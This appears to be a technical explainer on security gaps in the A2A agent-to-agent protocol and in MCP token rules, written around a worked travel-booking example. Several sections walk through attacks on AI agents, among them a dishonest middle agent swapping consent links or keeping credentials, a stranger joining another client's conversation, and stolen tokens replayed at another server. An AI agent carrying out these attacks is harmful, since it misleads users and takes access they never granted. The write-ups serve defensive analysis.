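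Someone who finds an old notification in a log can replay it with the secret still attached. The assistant cannot treat every repeat as an attack, because agents are allowed to deliver a notification twice. A repeated "completed" message does little harm, but a repeated approval request could make the assistant ask the user to approve something they have already approved.

The .NET guide suggests timestamps or single-use numbers. The assistant can protect itself more simply by treating each notification as a prompt to call GetTask with a fresh token, and acting only on the reply. This also defeats forged notifications, but it requires an extra request each time. *Push Notifications*, the documentation of a community-made kit, says the kit's server sends a notification at every change of state. Even so, an overnight report should not need many extra requests.

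### What the official software kits check

Most developers build on a software kit rather than on the specification, so its defaults matter a great deal. The official kits differ considerably.

The .NET kit stores the webhook's address and secrets, but it does not block internal addresses, test whether a notification is genuine or include a safe way to compare secrets. An ordinary comparison can take slightly longer when more characters match, which may help an attacker guess the secret. The kit also does not link tasks and webhooks to the client that created them. Unless the developer adds that link, any client that can reach the server and knows a task's identifier could register a webhook for it.

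The Go kit is stricter. It has blocked requests into internal networks by default since version 2.4.0, released on 28 July 2026, according to A2A Project's release notes, *a2aproject/a2a-go v2.4.0* (2026).

The Python kit's maintainers have been more reluctant. In March 2026 a contributor, amit-raut, proposed in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that the kit reject Agent Cards with internal addresses. A maintainer replied that A2A allows agents to run at such addresses, so the developer has to decide which ones are acceptable. That is a fair point for a company whose agents all run on its own network, but the kit could still have a safe default that developers can switch off. ishymko's plan has one set of optional rules for both cards and webhooks, but as of June 2026 nobody had been assigned to it. The Python kit does record who owns each task, which makes it easier to stop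 a stranger from registering a webhook for that task.

### Streams that survive revocation

Suppose the assistant's company discovers at 20:00 that someone copied the assistant's token and used it to open a second stream before 18:10. The token has already expired, and revoking it won't close the second stream if the reporting agent checked the token only when the stream opened. A2A allows several streams for one task and requires the agent to send the same events to all of them, and closing the assistant's own stream does not close the thief's.

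Lotfi and colleagues list streams that continue after revocation among their findings, again without a worked attack. However, the same fault has occurred in widely used software. In February 2025, GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and testing code, fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-1198) in which a connection could keep receiving data after the user revoked the personal access token used to open it (GitLab, 2025). The flaw was in ActionCable, the part of the Ruby on Rails web framework that handles live connections.

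One of GitLab's own engineers found the flaw, which GitLab rated 4.2 out of 10 for severity. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1198* (2025) classifies it as insufficient session expiration and records no known exploitation. The flaw is therefore evidence that the mistake is easy to make, but not that attackers have used it.

GitLab had already fixed the same problem in another streaming endpoint in late 2024, and both flaws affected versions from 16.11 onwards. Developers can evidently add a check to one kind of connection and overlook another. In A2A, SendStreamingMessage and SubscribeToTask both open streams, so both need the check.

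Webhooks can outlast revocation in the same way, and they are harder to cut off because they do not depend on a connection. Restarting the server ends every stream, but a webhook stored in a database remains. Revoking the thief's token should include a search for any webhooks registered with it.

### Paused tasks with no time limit

A2A sets no limit on how long a task may stay in `INPUT_REQUIRED` or `AUTH_REQUIRED`. Lotfi and colleagues classify this as an availability risk because a client can start thousands of tasks that need an answer and never reply, leaving the agent to store them all. A user who forgets to answer one request causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

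A user's permissions can also change during a long pause. If the user approves the database access three weeks late, they may have changed jobs by then. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, a practitioner's guide, recommends a deadline for each step, after which the task fails or goes to someone else. It also advises that a resumed task keep the identity and scope of the original request. This prevents the task from gaining extra access when it resumes, but the server should still check that the user has kept the access they had.

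For the overnight report, a deadline of noon the next day would give the user a morning to respond. The .NET guide recommends automatically deleting abandoned tasks after a set time, and developers have to build that feature themselves.

### What a server should check again

The specification requires a check on every request. This is enough for polling, but with streams, webhooks and pauses, hours can pass without a request from the client. A careful server would check at these moments:

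| Moment | What to check |
|---|---|
| Each request | The token's signature, audience and expiry, and the client's access to the task |
| Each event on a stream | Whether the token has expired or been revoked |
| Each webhook notification | Whether the client that registered the webhook may still see the task, and where the address now leads |
| Each read of the user's data | Whether the user's approval still stands |
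| The end of each pause | Whether the new approval covers the next step, and whether the user still has access |

Checking before each event on a stream takes few queries when the stream is quiet. If the reporting agent sends 40 updates overnight, it queries the authorisation server 40 times. A check once a minute would take 720 queries and could still leak up to a minute of updates. On a busy stream, the server could reuse each answer for perhaps 30 seconds.

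A server that checks tokens only locally cannot detect revocation, but it can close the stream when the token expires. With ten-minute tokens, a revoked client receives updates for at most ten more minutes. The assistant cannot send a new token over an open stream, because events travel in only one direction, so it has to open a new stream every ten minutes. It can open the next stream before the old one closes, and each new stream begins with the task's current state, which limits the disruption.

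Webhooks need a different check because the client's token is meant to expire before most notifications go out. The server has to record which account registered each webhook and check that account's access instead of the token. If the company disables the assistant's account at 21:00, the reporting agent should withhold the 06:00 notification, even though the webhook's address and secret are still correct.

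## A chain of three agents and a request for credentials

The Lisbon trip may need a third agent. The user gives the job to the assistant (agent A), A delegates it to the booking agent (B), and B passes the flights to the airline's agent (C). The user wants to pay with air miles, which a separate loyalty company manages. C therefore needs a token for the user's miles account, but it communicates only with B.

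C can pause its task in the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state and leave B, its client, to obtain the token. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls whatever comes back a "credential", which may be an OAuth token or a person's approval of a risky step.

### How the request climbs to the user

C does not have to use the pause. If it can message the user directly, it may do so, and the specification describes the pause as a fallback. In the Lisbon chain, the request would take this route:

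1. C moves its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and attaches a message that explains what it needs.
2. B, as C's client, has to respond. It can supply the credential, ask another person or agent for it, or reply to C to negotiate or refuse. B has no access to the miles, so it pauses the task that it is carrying out for A.
3. A learns of B's pause and asks the user.
4. The user approves at the loyalty company's authorisation server, which issues a token to C.
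5. C resumes work, and B and A follow once they notice.

The paused task at C might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "task-c-118",
  "contextId": "ctx-c-52",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-7",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [{ "text": "I need access to the passenger's miles
                           account to pay 12,000 miles." }]
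    }
  }
}
```

This object has no field for the user, A or the whole chain. B writes its own explanation for A in a separate task, and may shorten C's request to "The airline needs access to your miles". A cannot look up the original, because C's task belongs to B. MuleSoft, an integration software company, builds its agent networks the same way. According to its *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each coordinating agent creates its own task and context identifiers for the requests it receives.

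A chain can also form a loop. If C asked A for help while A was waiting for B and B was waiting for C, all three tasks could stay paused indefinitely. Lotfi and colleagues list this kind of deadlock among the protocol's flaws.

### Three sets of rules for the credential

In May 2025, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* version 0.2.1 directed the client to obtain the new credential outside A2A and provide it in its next message. Depending on the situation, the client could send the credential to the agent as ordinary message data or use it with the other system itself. In the Lisbon chain, A would put the miles token into a message to B, and B would copy it into a message to C. If the token is a bearer token, B can spend the miles until it expires. The token may also end up in B's task history, and in the input of B's language model unless other software removes it first.

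Version 1.0 requires agents to arrange for a separate channel for credentials, unless the two sides have agreed on another method or use an extension that defines one. The specification's security advice only recommends the separate channel. For credentials sent inside messages, it recommends tying them to the agent that requested them and encrypting them so that only that agent can read them.

OAuth's authorisation code flow is one way to provide the separate channel, although A2A does not prescribe it. C puts a link to the loyalty company's login page in its status message, and B and A pass the link up to the user. Once the user approves, the authorisation code goes to C's registered return address, so the token never passes through B.

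However, B handles the link, so a dishonest B could replace it with one that requests access for itself. The login page would then name the booking agent instead of the airline, but someone who has just asked for a booking might not find that odd. C, meanwhile, can tell that somebody approved access to a miles account, but not whether that person is the one travelling. A dishonest customer could therefore pay for the flight with someone else's miles by getting that person to open the link and approve access. To prevent this, C would have to know which user started the chain.

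A later working draft adds section 7.6.4, which contains the rules already mentioned for the overnight report: a pause authorizes nothing by itself, and an agent must not assume that the resulting credential covers later messages. As AGNTCY quotes the draft, the implementation, the issuer or an extension can allow such reuse, but A2A does not define the credential's scope, format, validity or revocation. Suppose the user approves 12,000 miles for a flight, the flight sells out, and B asks for a different one at 15,000. Under the draft, C cannot assume the first approval covers the new price.

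| Version | How the agent gets the credential | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.1 (May 2025) | The client may send it in a message | Not stated |
| 1.0 (March 2026) | Through a separate channel, unless the two sides agree otherwise | Not stated |
| Working draft (2026) | As in 1.0 | Nothing by default; the implementation, the issuer or an extension defines it |

The draft rules out a bad assumption but does not define what an approval covers. An airline's software could treat one approval as valid for the whole task and still comply, provided the airline had defined approvals that way.

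Some developers are using extensions to define how agents request credentials. The experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* from a2aproject lets an agent ask its client for verifiable credentials during a task. Verifiable credentials are signed statements, for example about a qualification, that the recipient can check for itself. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues for this approach, saying that agents have no standard way to prove whose authority they act on.

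### MuleSoft's gateway takes the token out of the message

A product built for version 0.3 shows how credentials inside messages work in practice. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a rule set for a gateway, which stands between the client and the remote agent. The gateway expects the extra token in the body of the request:

```
"message": {
  "role": "user",
  "taskId": "task-c-118",
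  "parts": [{
    "kind": "data",
    "data": {
      "auth_credentials": { "accessToken": "eyJhbGci..." }
    }
  }]
}
```

The gateway processes each request as follows:

1. It looks for the token in the message. It assumes that every request needs one, except requests for the Agent Card.
2. If there is no token, it checks whether it has stored one for this user.
3. If it has not, it replies with an `auth-required` task. The reply gives the addresses of the authorisation server and the scopes the client should request.
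4. When the client sends a token, the gateway moves it to the `Authorization` header and deletes it from the body.
5. It forwards the request to the remote agent.

The fourth step puts the token back where A2A normally keeps credentials, so the remote agent's language model should not see it. But the gateway protects only what comes after it. If the gateway is in front of C, both A and B have already handled a readable token, and either may have logged the message.

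The new token also replaces any token already in the header, which may be the one that identifies B. MuleSoft therefore advises checking the original token before this policy runs. If an administrator gets the order wrong, nobody verifies who B is.

The administrator sets the scopes in advance, so the gateway requests the same permissions whether C wants to read the miles balance or spend it. The gateway also stores tokens by user, not by task, so a token the user approved for the Lisbon trip can be used for a trip to Oslo an hour later if it has not expired. This is convenient and avoids consent fatigue, but the draft tells agents not to assume this kind of reuse without a rule that allows it.

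A more serious problem could arise because the gateway identifies a user by the first identifier it finds in the incoming `Authorization` header's token, checking `sub` first. If B logs in as itself, `sub` typically names B, so all of B's customers look like one user to the gateway. Under the documented rules, the gateway could then attach one customer's token to another customer's request. B can avoid this by using tokens that name the customer, and an administrator should test for the problem before turning the policy on.

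### How A2ABreak searched the specification

Lotfi and colleagues, from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, published A2ABreak, their search of the specification for gaps, in September 2026. It does not test any running agents. Language models do most of the work, with people checking the results between stages:

1. The models read version 1.0 twice, once for definitions and once for rules marked "must", "should" or "may". After merging the two sets and checking them against the text, they have 929 statements.
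2. Of these, 283 describe states or changes of state. The models turn them into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every state an interaction can be in and every permitted move between states. The final map has 37 states and 76 transitions, including the one from a working task to a paused one.
3. The models look for moves that lack a check, such as one that reaches sensitive data without asking who the caller is. Five runs produced 17 different candidate flaws.
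4. The models then try to refute each candidate by looking for a rule that would prevent the attack. Three of the four researchers review the survivors by hand.

| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| The models refuted it | 1 |
| It duplicated another candidate | 1 |
| The researchers refuted it | 4 |
| The researchers confirmed it | 11 |

The models caught only one of the five wrong candidates, so the human review was essential. It took 15 minutes or less per finding, and a complete run of the models costs about $41.

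A candidate counts only if the attack works when every party is "fully compliant", meaning that each one follows all the "must" and "should" rules and turns on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. A forged card that a signature check would have exposed does not qualify. The attacker must follow the rules too, whether as a client, a remote agent or an agent in the middle of a chain. The test is demanding because it excludes ordinary carelessness, which causes many real break-ins.

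The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it for attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because an existing rule prevented them. This suggests the map helps, although the comparison was uneven (two runs against five) and newer models may need less help.

Lotfi and colleagues call their work the first systematic security analysis of A2A. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark *A2ASecBench* at the machine learning conference ICLR and call it the first comprehensive evaluation of systems that use such protocols.

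### What the F1 score measures

A2ABreak reports a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 11 out of 15 after removing the duplicate. Recall is the share of real flaws that the method finds. The paper's summary of results does not give it, but the F1 score combines the two, so it is possible to work backwards. With precision P and recall R,

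F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = (0.846 × 0.733) / (1.467 − 0.846) ≈ 1.00.

The researchers reviewed only the candidates that A2ABreak produced, and they measured its recall against the 11 flaws they confirmed among them. Its recall of 100% doesn't show that it found every flaw in the specification, because a flaw it missed could not lower the score. If the specification had 20 such flaws, recall would be 55% and the F1 score about 63%.

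The paper's other test, which gives a better idea of what the method may miss, applied the map-building stages to 14 older protocols that experts had already mapped. A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, or 71%, even with a language model judging whether differently named items matched. The method can miss a flaw if a transition is missing from the map. The A2A map may be more complete, since people checked it between stages, but there is no expert map to compare it with.

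Two problems reported to the A2A project in March 2026 provide a small outside check on A2ABreak's list. Both reports came from amit-raut, the contributor who proposed blocking internal addresses on Agent Cards. The list includes one of the problems, an attack on conversation contexts, but omits the other, the internal addresses, which A2A permits. Two reports are far too few to estimate recall, but the one on contexts means that at least one of the paper's 11 "new" vulnerabilities was not entirely new.

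### The user's identity disappears after the first hop

Because A2A messages do not name the user, C may know only that B is calling. In the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe, B is dishonest. When C asks for a credential, the request reaches the user as if it came from A. The user cannot tell which agent is requesting access, how many agents are involved or whether the request is genuine.

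The researchers conclude from this that neither the user nor the service that issues the credential can make an informed decision, and that B can keep any credential that passes through it and use it later.

B can keep the credential only if it passes through B, which version 1.0 allows only by agreement. Even then, a fully compliant system would tie the credential to C, so B could not use it. The researchers reply that this protection cannot work in a chain because A2A never identifies the agent that originally asked. They have a point, since B could replace C's public key with its own before passing the request on. But B gets nothing if the loyalty company already knows C's key and sends the token straight to C.

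Neither channel solves the problem of the uninformed decision. OAuth reduces it somewhat, because the loyalty company's login page can show which client will receive the token. The page can't show that the request came through B, or that A's user wanted a flight to Lisbon.

Losing the user's identity also causes problems when nobody is attacking. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the data company Eon that passes questions to other agents. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can depend on the user's team and region, so an agent that doesn't know who is asking may give the wrong number. The assistant's developers found no proper place for the user's identity in A2A, so they put it in the context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`.

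This works at Eon because the company runs both agents. The receiving agent also reads the data catalogue with the user's own token, so a false name in the identifier should not be enough to gain access to the catalogue. If an agent relied on the identifier alone, any client could impersonate another user by writing that user's name into it. Schifter points out that version 1.0 discourages clients from creating their own context identifiers unless they know how the server will treat them.

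### Authority that grows with each pause

Lotfi and colleagues also list "auth scope amplification", which they class as a way for an agent to gain more privileges than it should. They trace it to the rules on pausing for authorisation but do not work out an attack, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the loss of identity.

The rules leave several ways for authority to grow. C may need only to read the miles balance but ask for a token that can also spend miles. If B passes the request on in its own words, the user may approve "access to miles" without knowing that this includes spending them. C may then pause again to ask for the passport details, and later for the stored card. Each approval is reasonable when the user gives it, but if every token stays valid after its step ends, C finishes with all three permissions.

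The draft's rule on later messages addresses part of this, because C may no longer assume that an old approval covers a new step, but C can still ask for too much at the start. The loyalty company can best prevent that by issuing a token for one payment of 12,000 miles. It needs a request with the exact amount to do so, but A2A requires only an explanation, which can be free text.

### One client in another's conversation

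Eon used the context identifier to carry a name, but the identifier is meant to link the tasks in one conversation. When a client starts a new task with an existing identifier, the agent may use everything it has stored from that conversation.

Version 1.0 requires the agent to reject a context identifier that does not match the task identifier sent with it. This check does not apply to a new task, which has no identifier yet. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule requiring the caller to be the client that started the conversation. Another client with a valid login could therefore join the conversation about Lisbon and receive answers based on the user's travel plans. It could also add false information that affects the user's next booking.

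The attacker first needs the identifier. A long random one is practically impossible to guess, but the attacker may find it in a log, and an identifier in Eon's readable format would be easier to guess, so a server should not depend on the identifier staying secret.

It is debatable whether a fully compliant server would allow this attack. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to limit each caller's access to "tasks and other resources". If a stored conversation counts as a resource, the server must refuse the stranger, and the finding fails the paper's own test. The researchers read the requirement as covering only tasks. A maintainer's answer to amit-raut supports their reading. The maintainer said that the protocol does not require a context to be limited to one user, and that the agent's developer decides who may use it.

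amit-raut had proposed an optional check for the Python kit that would remember the first caller in each conversation and turn away anyone else. An automated reviewer noticed that the kit would keep this record only in memory. After a restart, the first caller to return would become the owner, even if that caller was the attacker.

Another maintainer, ishymko, explained in April 2026 that the kit tracks who owns each task because it stores tasks itself. It stores nothing by context and only passes the context identifier to the agent's code, which can look up the authenticated user and check access. This division of work is reasonable. However, ishymko also had to correct "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code for connecting A2A to Google's agent framework, and developers often copy samples.

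### The repairs and the models behind them

| Flaw | Proposed repair | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| One client enters another's conversation | The server ties each context to its creator and rejects others unless the owner has allowed them | Yes, in Alloy |
| Identity disappears along the chain | A signed record of the user and the chain travels with each request, and credentials work only for the right agent and service | Yes, in TLA+ |
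| Authority grows after a pause | None worked out separately | No |

The third formal check concerned proof that an agent has the skills it lists. Alloy and TLA+ are languages for describing a system precisely enough that a program can search it for situations that break a rule. For each of the three flaws, the researchers modelled A2A with its existing protections, and the program found a situation that broke the rule. After they added the repair, the rule held.

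These checks show that the repairs fix the problem as the researchers described it, but not that the description is right. A model that doesn't require servers to protect contexts will let a stranger in. The dispute is over whether version 1.0 requires that protection. The researchers did not test attacks on running agents or whether the repairs would break existing software kits, and they leave both to future work.

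The context repair would be fairly easy to adopt, since each server can store one more value and compare it. Carrying identity along a chain is harder. OAuth's token exchange could supply the signed record, but every agent in the chain would have to pass it on and every service would have to be able to read it. The record would also reveal the user's identity to every agent, including those that don't need it, although a pseudonym could reduce this problem. A more limited IETF draft carries the chain's details in signed tokens within trusted domains, which may not cover both an airline and an unrelated booking company.

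Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity flaws to the A2A project and proposed repairs. The project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and is discussing them with the researchers, but the paper reports no agreed change to the specification. The draft rules on approvals probably have a separate origin, because Ghumare was already describing them from documents read in mid-August. However, the researchers may have contacted the committee before publishing.

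### Gaps that the designers left on purpose

One objection to A2ABreak is that it counts design decisions as vulnerabilities. Under version 1.0, each agent defines its own authorisation model, and AGNTCY says the protocol deliberately leaves the meaning of an approval undefined. A2ABreak anticipated this objection and instructed its models not to count a vague reference to implementers as an intentional exclusion. A more generous reading of the specification would probably yield fewer than the 11 confirmed flaws.

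It matters more to the user whether somebody can close a gap than whether the gap is deliberate. The booking company can, without anyone's permission, stop strangers from entering its customers' conversations, so leaving the method to each developer is defensible. Even so, a sentence requiring an ownership check would be easy to add and might have prevented the mistakes in the project's samples.

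The loyalty company can likewise limit each of its own tokens to one payment, whatever A2A's rules are. This would be easier if the request arrived in a format the company's software could read, and an extension could define that format without changing the core protocol.

No single company can restore the user's identity across the chain. If A sends a signed record and B drops it, the airline's agent, C, never receives it. Eon could choose a format and use it at both ends, but an assistant, a booking company and an airline that have never dealt with each other need a format that all three already know. The argument for leaving the format to implementers is weakest here, because A2A is meant to connect agents from different companies.

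## The Model Context Protocol: a stricter set of token rules

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main agent-to-tool protocol, in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Like A2A, MCP relies on OAuth, but its specification also sets rules that A2A leaves to deployers, such as which server may accept a token and whether that server may pass it on.

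MCP's token rules are stricter than A2A's, but they apply only to servers that use authorisation, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. An MCP server with no login still conforms, whereas an A2A server must authenticate every request.

### Five versions

| Version | Change to the rules | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules | None |
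| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | A stranger calls the tools |
| June 2025 | Separate roles for tool server and authorisation server; tokens for one named server | A dishonest server uses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Extra scopes on request; client identity by web address | A thief gets a token with every scope; an attacker poses as a known client |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server replied | A client sends a login code to the wrong authorisation server |

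The March version's framework was based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with its later security corrections. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog lists the framework as that version's first major change. Clients that found no other login address fell back on standard ones, such as `/authorize` and `/token`. Descope, which sells login software, says the June version dropped this fallback.

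Since June 2025, the tool server has had to publish a document that names its authorisation server. The two can still run on the same machine, but if they are separate, an attacker who breaks into the tool server does not also get the key that signs tokens. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for June also lists a requirement that clients request each token for one named server.

### A token accepted by the wrong server

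Suppose a company has one MCP server for the canteen menu and another for payslips, and a single authorisation server issues tokens for both. An attacker has broken into the menu server. If the payslip server doesn't check the audience, the attack is simple:

1. An employee asks their assistant what is for lunch. The assistant gets a token and sends it to the menu server.
2. The attacker copies the token and sends it to the payslip server.
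3. The payslip server checks the signature, issuer and expiry, which are all correct, and finds the employee's name in `sub`.
4. It sends the employee's payslips to the attacker.

A scope check would also stop this attack if the token permitted only `menu:read`, but not if the company gave every token the same general scope, such as `employee`.

Under the current rules, the assistant must name the menu server when it asks the user for approval and again when it collects the token:

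```
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmenu.corp.example
```

The authorisation server writes this address into the token's `aud` claim. In the third step, the payslip server finds the menu server's address there instead of its own and must reject the token. The attacker can still use the token at the menu server, which they already control.

The protection works only if all three programs support it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that it depends on the authorisation server supporting the `resource` parameter. If the authorisation server ignores the parameter, the token may have no audience, and the payslip server has to reject the token unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. Employees at a company with an old authorisation server may therefore be unable to log in, which could tempt a developer to switch the check off.

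### The ban on passing tokens onward

Many MCP servers rely on another service. A calendar server, for example, calls the calendar company's API. The server may not forward the client's token to that service and must get a separate one from the service's own authorisation server. The changelogs have no specific entry for this ban. The closest is a June 2025 entry about a new page of security advice.

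Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if a server forwards any token it receives, someone with a stolen calendar token can send requests through it, and the calendar company's logs may not show who sent them. It also warns that clients could use a token the calendar company accepts to call the company directly, bypassing any limits the MCP server sets.

*MCP's Identity Crisis (2025)*, a developer's blog post, disputes the ban, arguing that gateways inside companies routinely forward tokens after checking them and that a second OAuth layer is too much work for many companies. The post's sample code checks the token's issuer, audience and expiry before forwarding it. Forwarding a checked token is reasonable if one company runs both the gateway and the service behind it. It is much riskier between companies, because the server in the middle can use the token at the other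 service for its own purposes.

### Extra scope when a task needs it

MCP's advice is to start with a small set of scopes and add to it. If an assistant with a token for reading documents tries to change one, the server should refuse with a 403 error and name the missing scope in a header:

```
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="docs:edit",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  resource_metadata="https://docs.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
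```

The assistant asks the user to approve `docs:edit`, gets a new token and tries again. The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this as "incremental scope consent" in its November changelog. It limits what a thief can do with a token stolen early in a task, which does not yet have the more dangerous permissions.

MCP can do this more easily than A2A because each tool call names the tool. Since July 2026, requests over the web also have to repeat the name in a header, so a gateway can tell a search from a cancellation without reading the message. A2A gateways have to interpret free text to do the same, as in the example of the booking agent's three skills.

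However, the rules have two weaknesses. First, clients are supposed to request their old scopes along with each new one, so that they don't lose permissions they still need. A token's permissions can therefore grow steadily during a long task. Second, if the server doesn't specify a scope at the start, the client should request every scope the server lists. If that list covers everything the server offers, clients may get full access from the first request.

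MCP's rules on token lifetime are hardly stricter than A2A's. Authorisation servers "should" issue short-lived access tokens, but the specification does not define "short".

### Client identity by web address

An authorisation server needs the identity of the program requesting access and the address to which it should send the user's approval. OAuth clients traditionally register in advance, which is impractical when thousands of assistants may connect to thousands of tool servers. MCP at first recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program sends its name and return address and immediately receives an identifier.

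An attacker can abuse this by registering as "Travel Assistant" with their own return address and sending the user a link to the real login page. If the user approves, the authorisation code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 114 of 119 servers accepted any return address. PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login and has the secret that goes with it.

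Since November 2025, MCP has recommended that a client use a web address as its identifier. The address leads to a document like this one, which contains the three fields that Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Travel Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
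}
```

The authorisation server fetches the document, checks that `client_id` exactly matches the document's address, and accepts only the return addresses listed there. The attacker cannot add a return address to a document on `assistant.example`, but they can publish their own document under a similar domain, so the user still has to read the domain on the approval page.

The method also works poorly for programs on the user's computer, which typically receive the code at a `localhost` address. The document can't show which program is listening there, so another program could use the assistant's identity and collect the code. MCP recommends showing the user an extra warning in this case.

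The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, but MCP's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. The replacement, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was still an IETF draft under revision that month.

The July version also addresses the mix-up attack, in which an attacker runs one of the many authorisation servers a client uses. The attacker gets the user to log in at an honest server while the client is set to use the attacker's, so the client sends the honest server's authorisation code and the PKCE secret to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires clients to compare the issuer named in the reply with the expected one. However, authorisation servers "should" name the issuer but don't have to, and if an honest server leaves it out, the client has nothing to compare.

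### How many servers follow the rules

Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reported that companies announced support for the July version within days, but most servers took longer to adopt it. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted a random sample of 1,000 servers from the official registry in October and again in November. Of the 549 servers whose version they could determine in November, 400 (72.9%) answered only in the older style, down from 79.7% a month earlier. Only 27 of the 422 older-style servers they could compare across both months had added the new version, and 16 of those were under one domain.

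In November, 523 servers still answered in the older style, including 123 that also supported the new one. They reported these versions:

| Version | Servers |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 338 |
| June 2025 | 65 |
| March 2025 | 103 |
| November 2024 | 17 |

So 120 of them, or 23%, used a version from before MCP required each token to be issued for one named server. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) similarly warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably rest on outdated assumptions. But a version number does not show which checks a server makes. Wang and colleagues also did not log in to any server, so the versions of another 275 servers that required a login are unknown. Token rules matter most for those servers.

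Zhou and colleagues used search engines for internet-connected devices to find 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys. Most of the servers without authentication that they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. For example, 81 accepted logins with PKCE missing or weakened. The researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration, the source of the most common flaw, so the sample is not random.

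*Exposed by Design (2026)* reports that a much higher share of internet-facing servers, 91.8%, has no authentication. The difference suggests the result depends heavily on how researchers find servers. The study attributes the missing authentication more to defaults than to careless developers, because MCP began with programs on the user's own machine and a common starter kit creates a web server with no login.

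Defaults can also make access stricter. Smithery, a hosting platform, puts a central OAuth login in front of its servers, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem (2026)* found no servers there that allowed access without a login. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% allowed it, though that was only seven servers.

Surveys of the public internet miss the servers inside companies. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication (2026)* describes internal servers with no login and others where every caller shared one fixed key. With a shared key, the server can't tell callers apart, and the company can't cut off one caller without replacing everyone's key.

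It is harder to say how many servers would reject the canteen token. WorkOS, which sells login services, says the `resource` parameter and audience checks are "still widely omitted" but gives no figures. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested for them. A researcher could do so by getting a valid token for one server and trying it at another that uses the same authorisation server.

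### An A2A agent that calls MCP tools

Suppose the assistant sends the Lisbon trip to the booking agent over A2A, and the booking agent adds the flight to the user's calendar through the calendar company's MCP server. The booking agent is the remote agent in A2A and the client in MCP, so it needs its own calendar token.

The audience rule still applies when the two connections are joined. If the booking agent forwards the assistant's token, the calendar server has to reject it. But the rule protects only the second connection, between the booking agent and the calendar server. If the booking agent accepts a stolen token that was meant for another service, it will start the thief's task and may use a valid calendar token to carry it out, which the calendar server cannot detect.

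The booking agent's web address also reaches the calendar company, so the company's approval page can show who wants access. The page cannot show that the request began with the assistant, because MCP identifies only the immediate client.

The token identifies the user if the user approved access at the calendar company, but only the booking agent if the agent logged in as itself. In the second case, the agent could act as a confused deputy and write to the wrong customer's calendar, even though the token would pass every check in MCP's rules. MCP also advises servers to tie stored data, such as a half-finished shopping basket, to the user in the token. Servers couldn't do this with a token that identifies only the booking agent, and the same problem could arise at MuleSoft's gateway.

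Some servers don't record which caller an approval belongs to, even when the token is correct. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile (2026)* describes servers that store an approval for the whole server instead of for one caller, so other agents can use it later. If the calendar server did this, the booking agent's next customer might get access to the previous customer's appointments.

A request for extra scope can lose detail when the booking agent passes it on over A2A. If the calendar server asks for `calendar:write`, the booking agent has to pause its A2A task and pass the request to the assistant, as with the air miles. The server's request names the scope in a fixed header field, but the A2A message may contain only "I need access to your calendar". The approval page can still show the exact permission if the booking agent includes the right link.

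Inside one company, an MCP extension can avoid the browser by letting a client request tokens for an MCP server directly from the company's own login system, according to Parecki (2025), who worked on the specification. This is harder for the booking agent and the calendar because they belong to different companies. The OpenID Foundation's *Call for Participation* invites companies to test how an agent in one organisation can reach MCP servers in another. MCP's July 2026 specification still does not cover delegation, according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026).

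Revocation does not carry over between agents either. If the user cancels the trip and revokes the assistant's token, the booking agent's calendar token still works until it expires, and a refresh token may extend the agent's access for weeks. To end that access sooner, the user has to revoke it separately at the calendar company, and may not remember having granted it.

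## Agent payments: signed mandates and limited payment tokens

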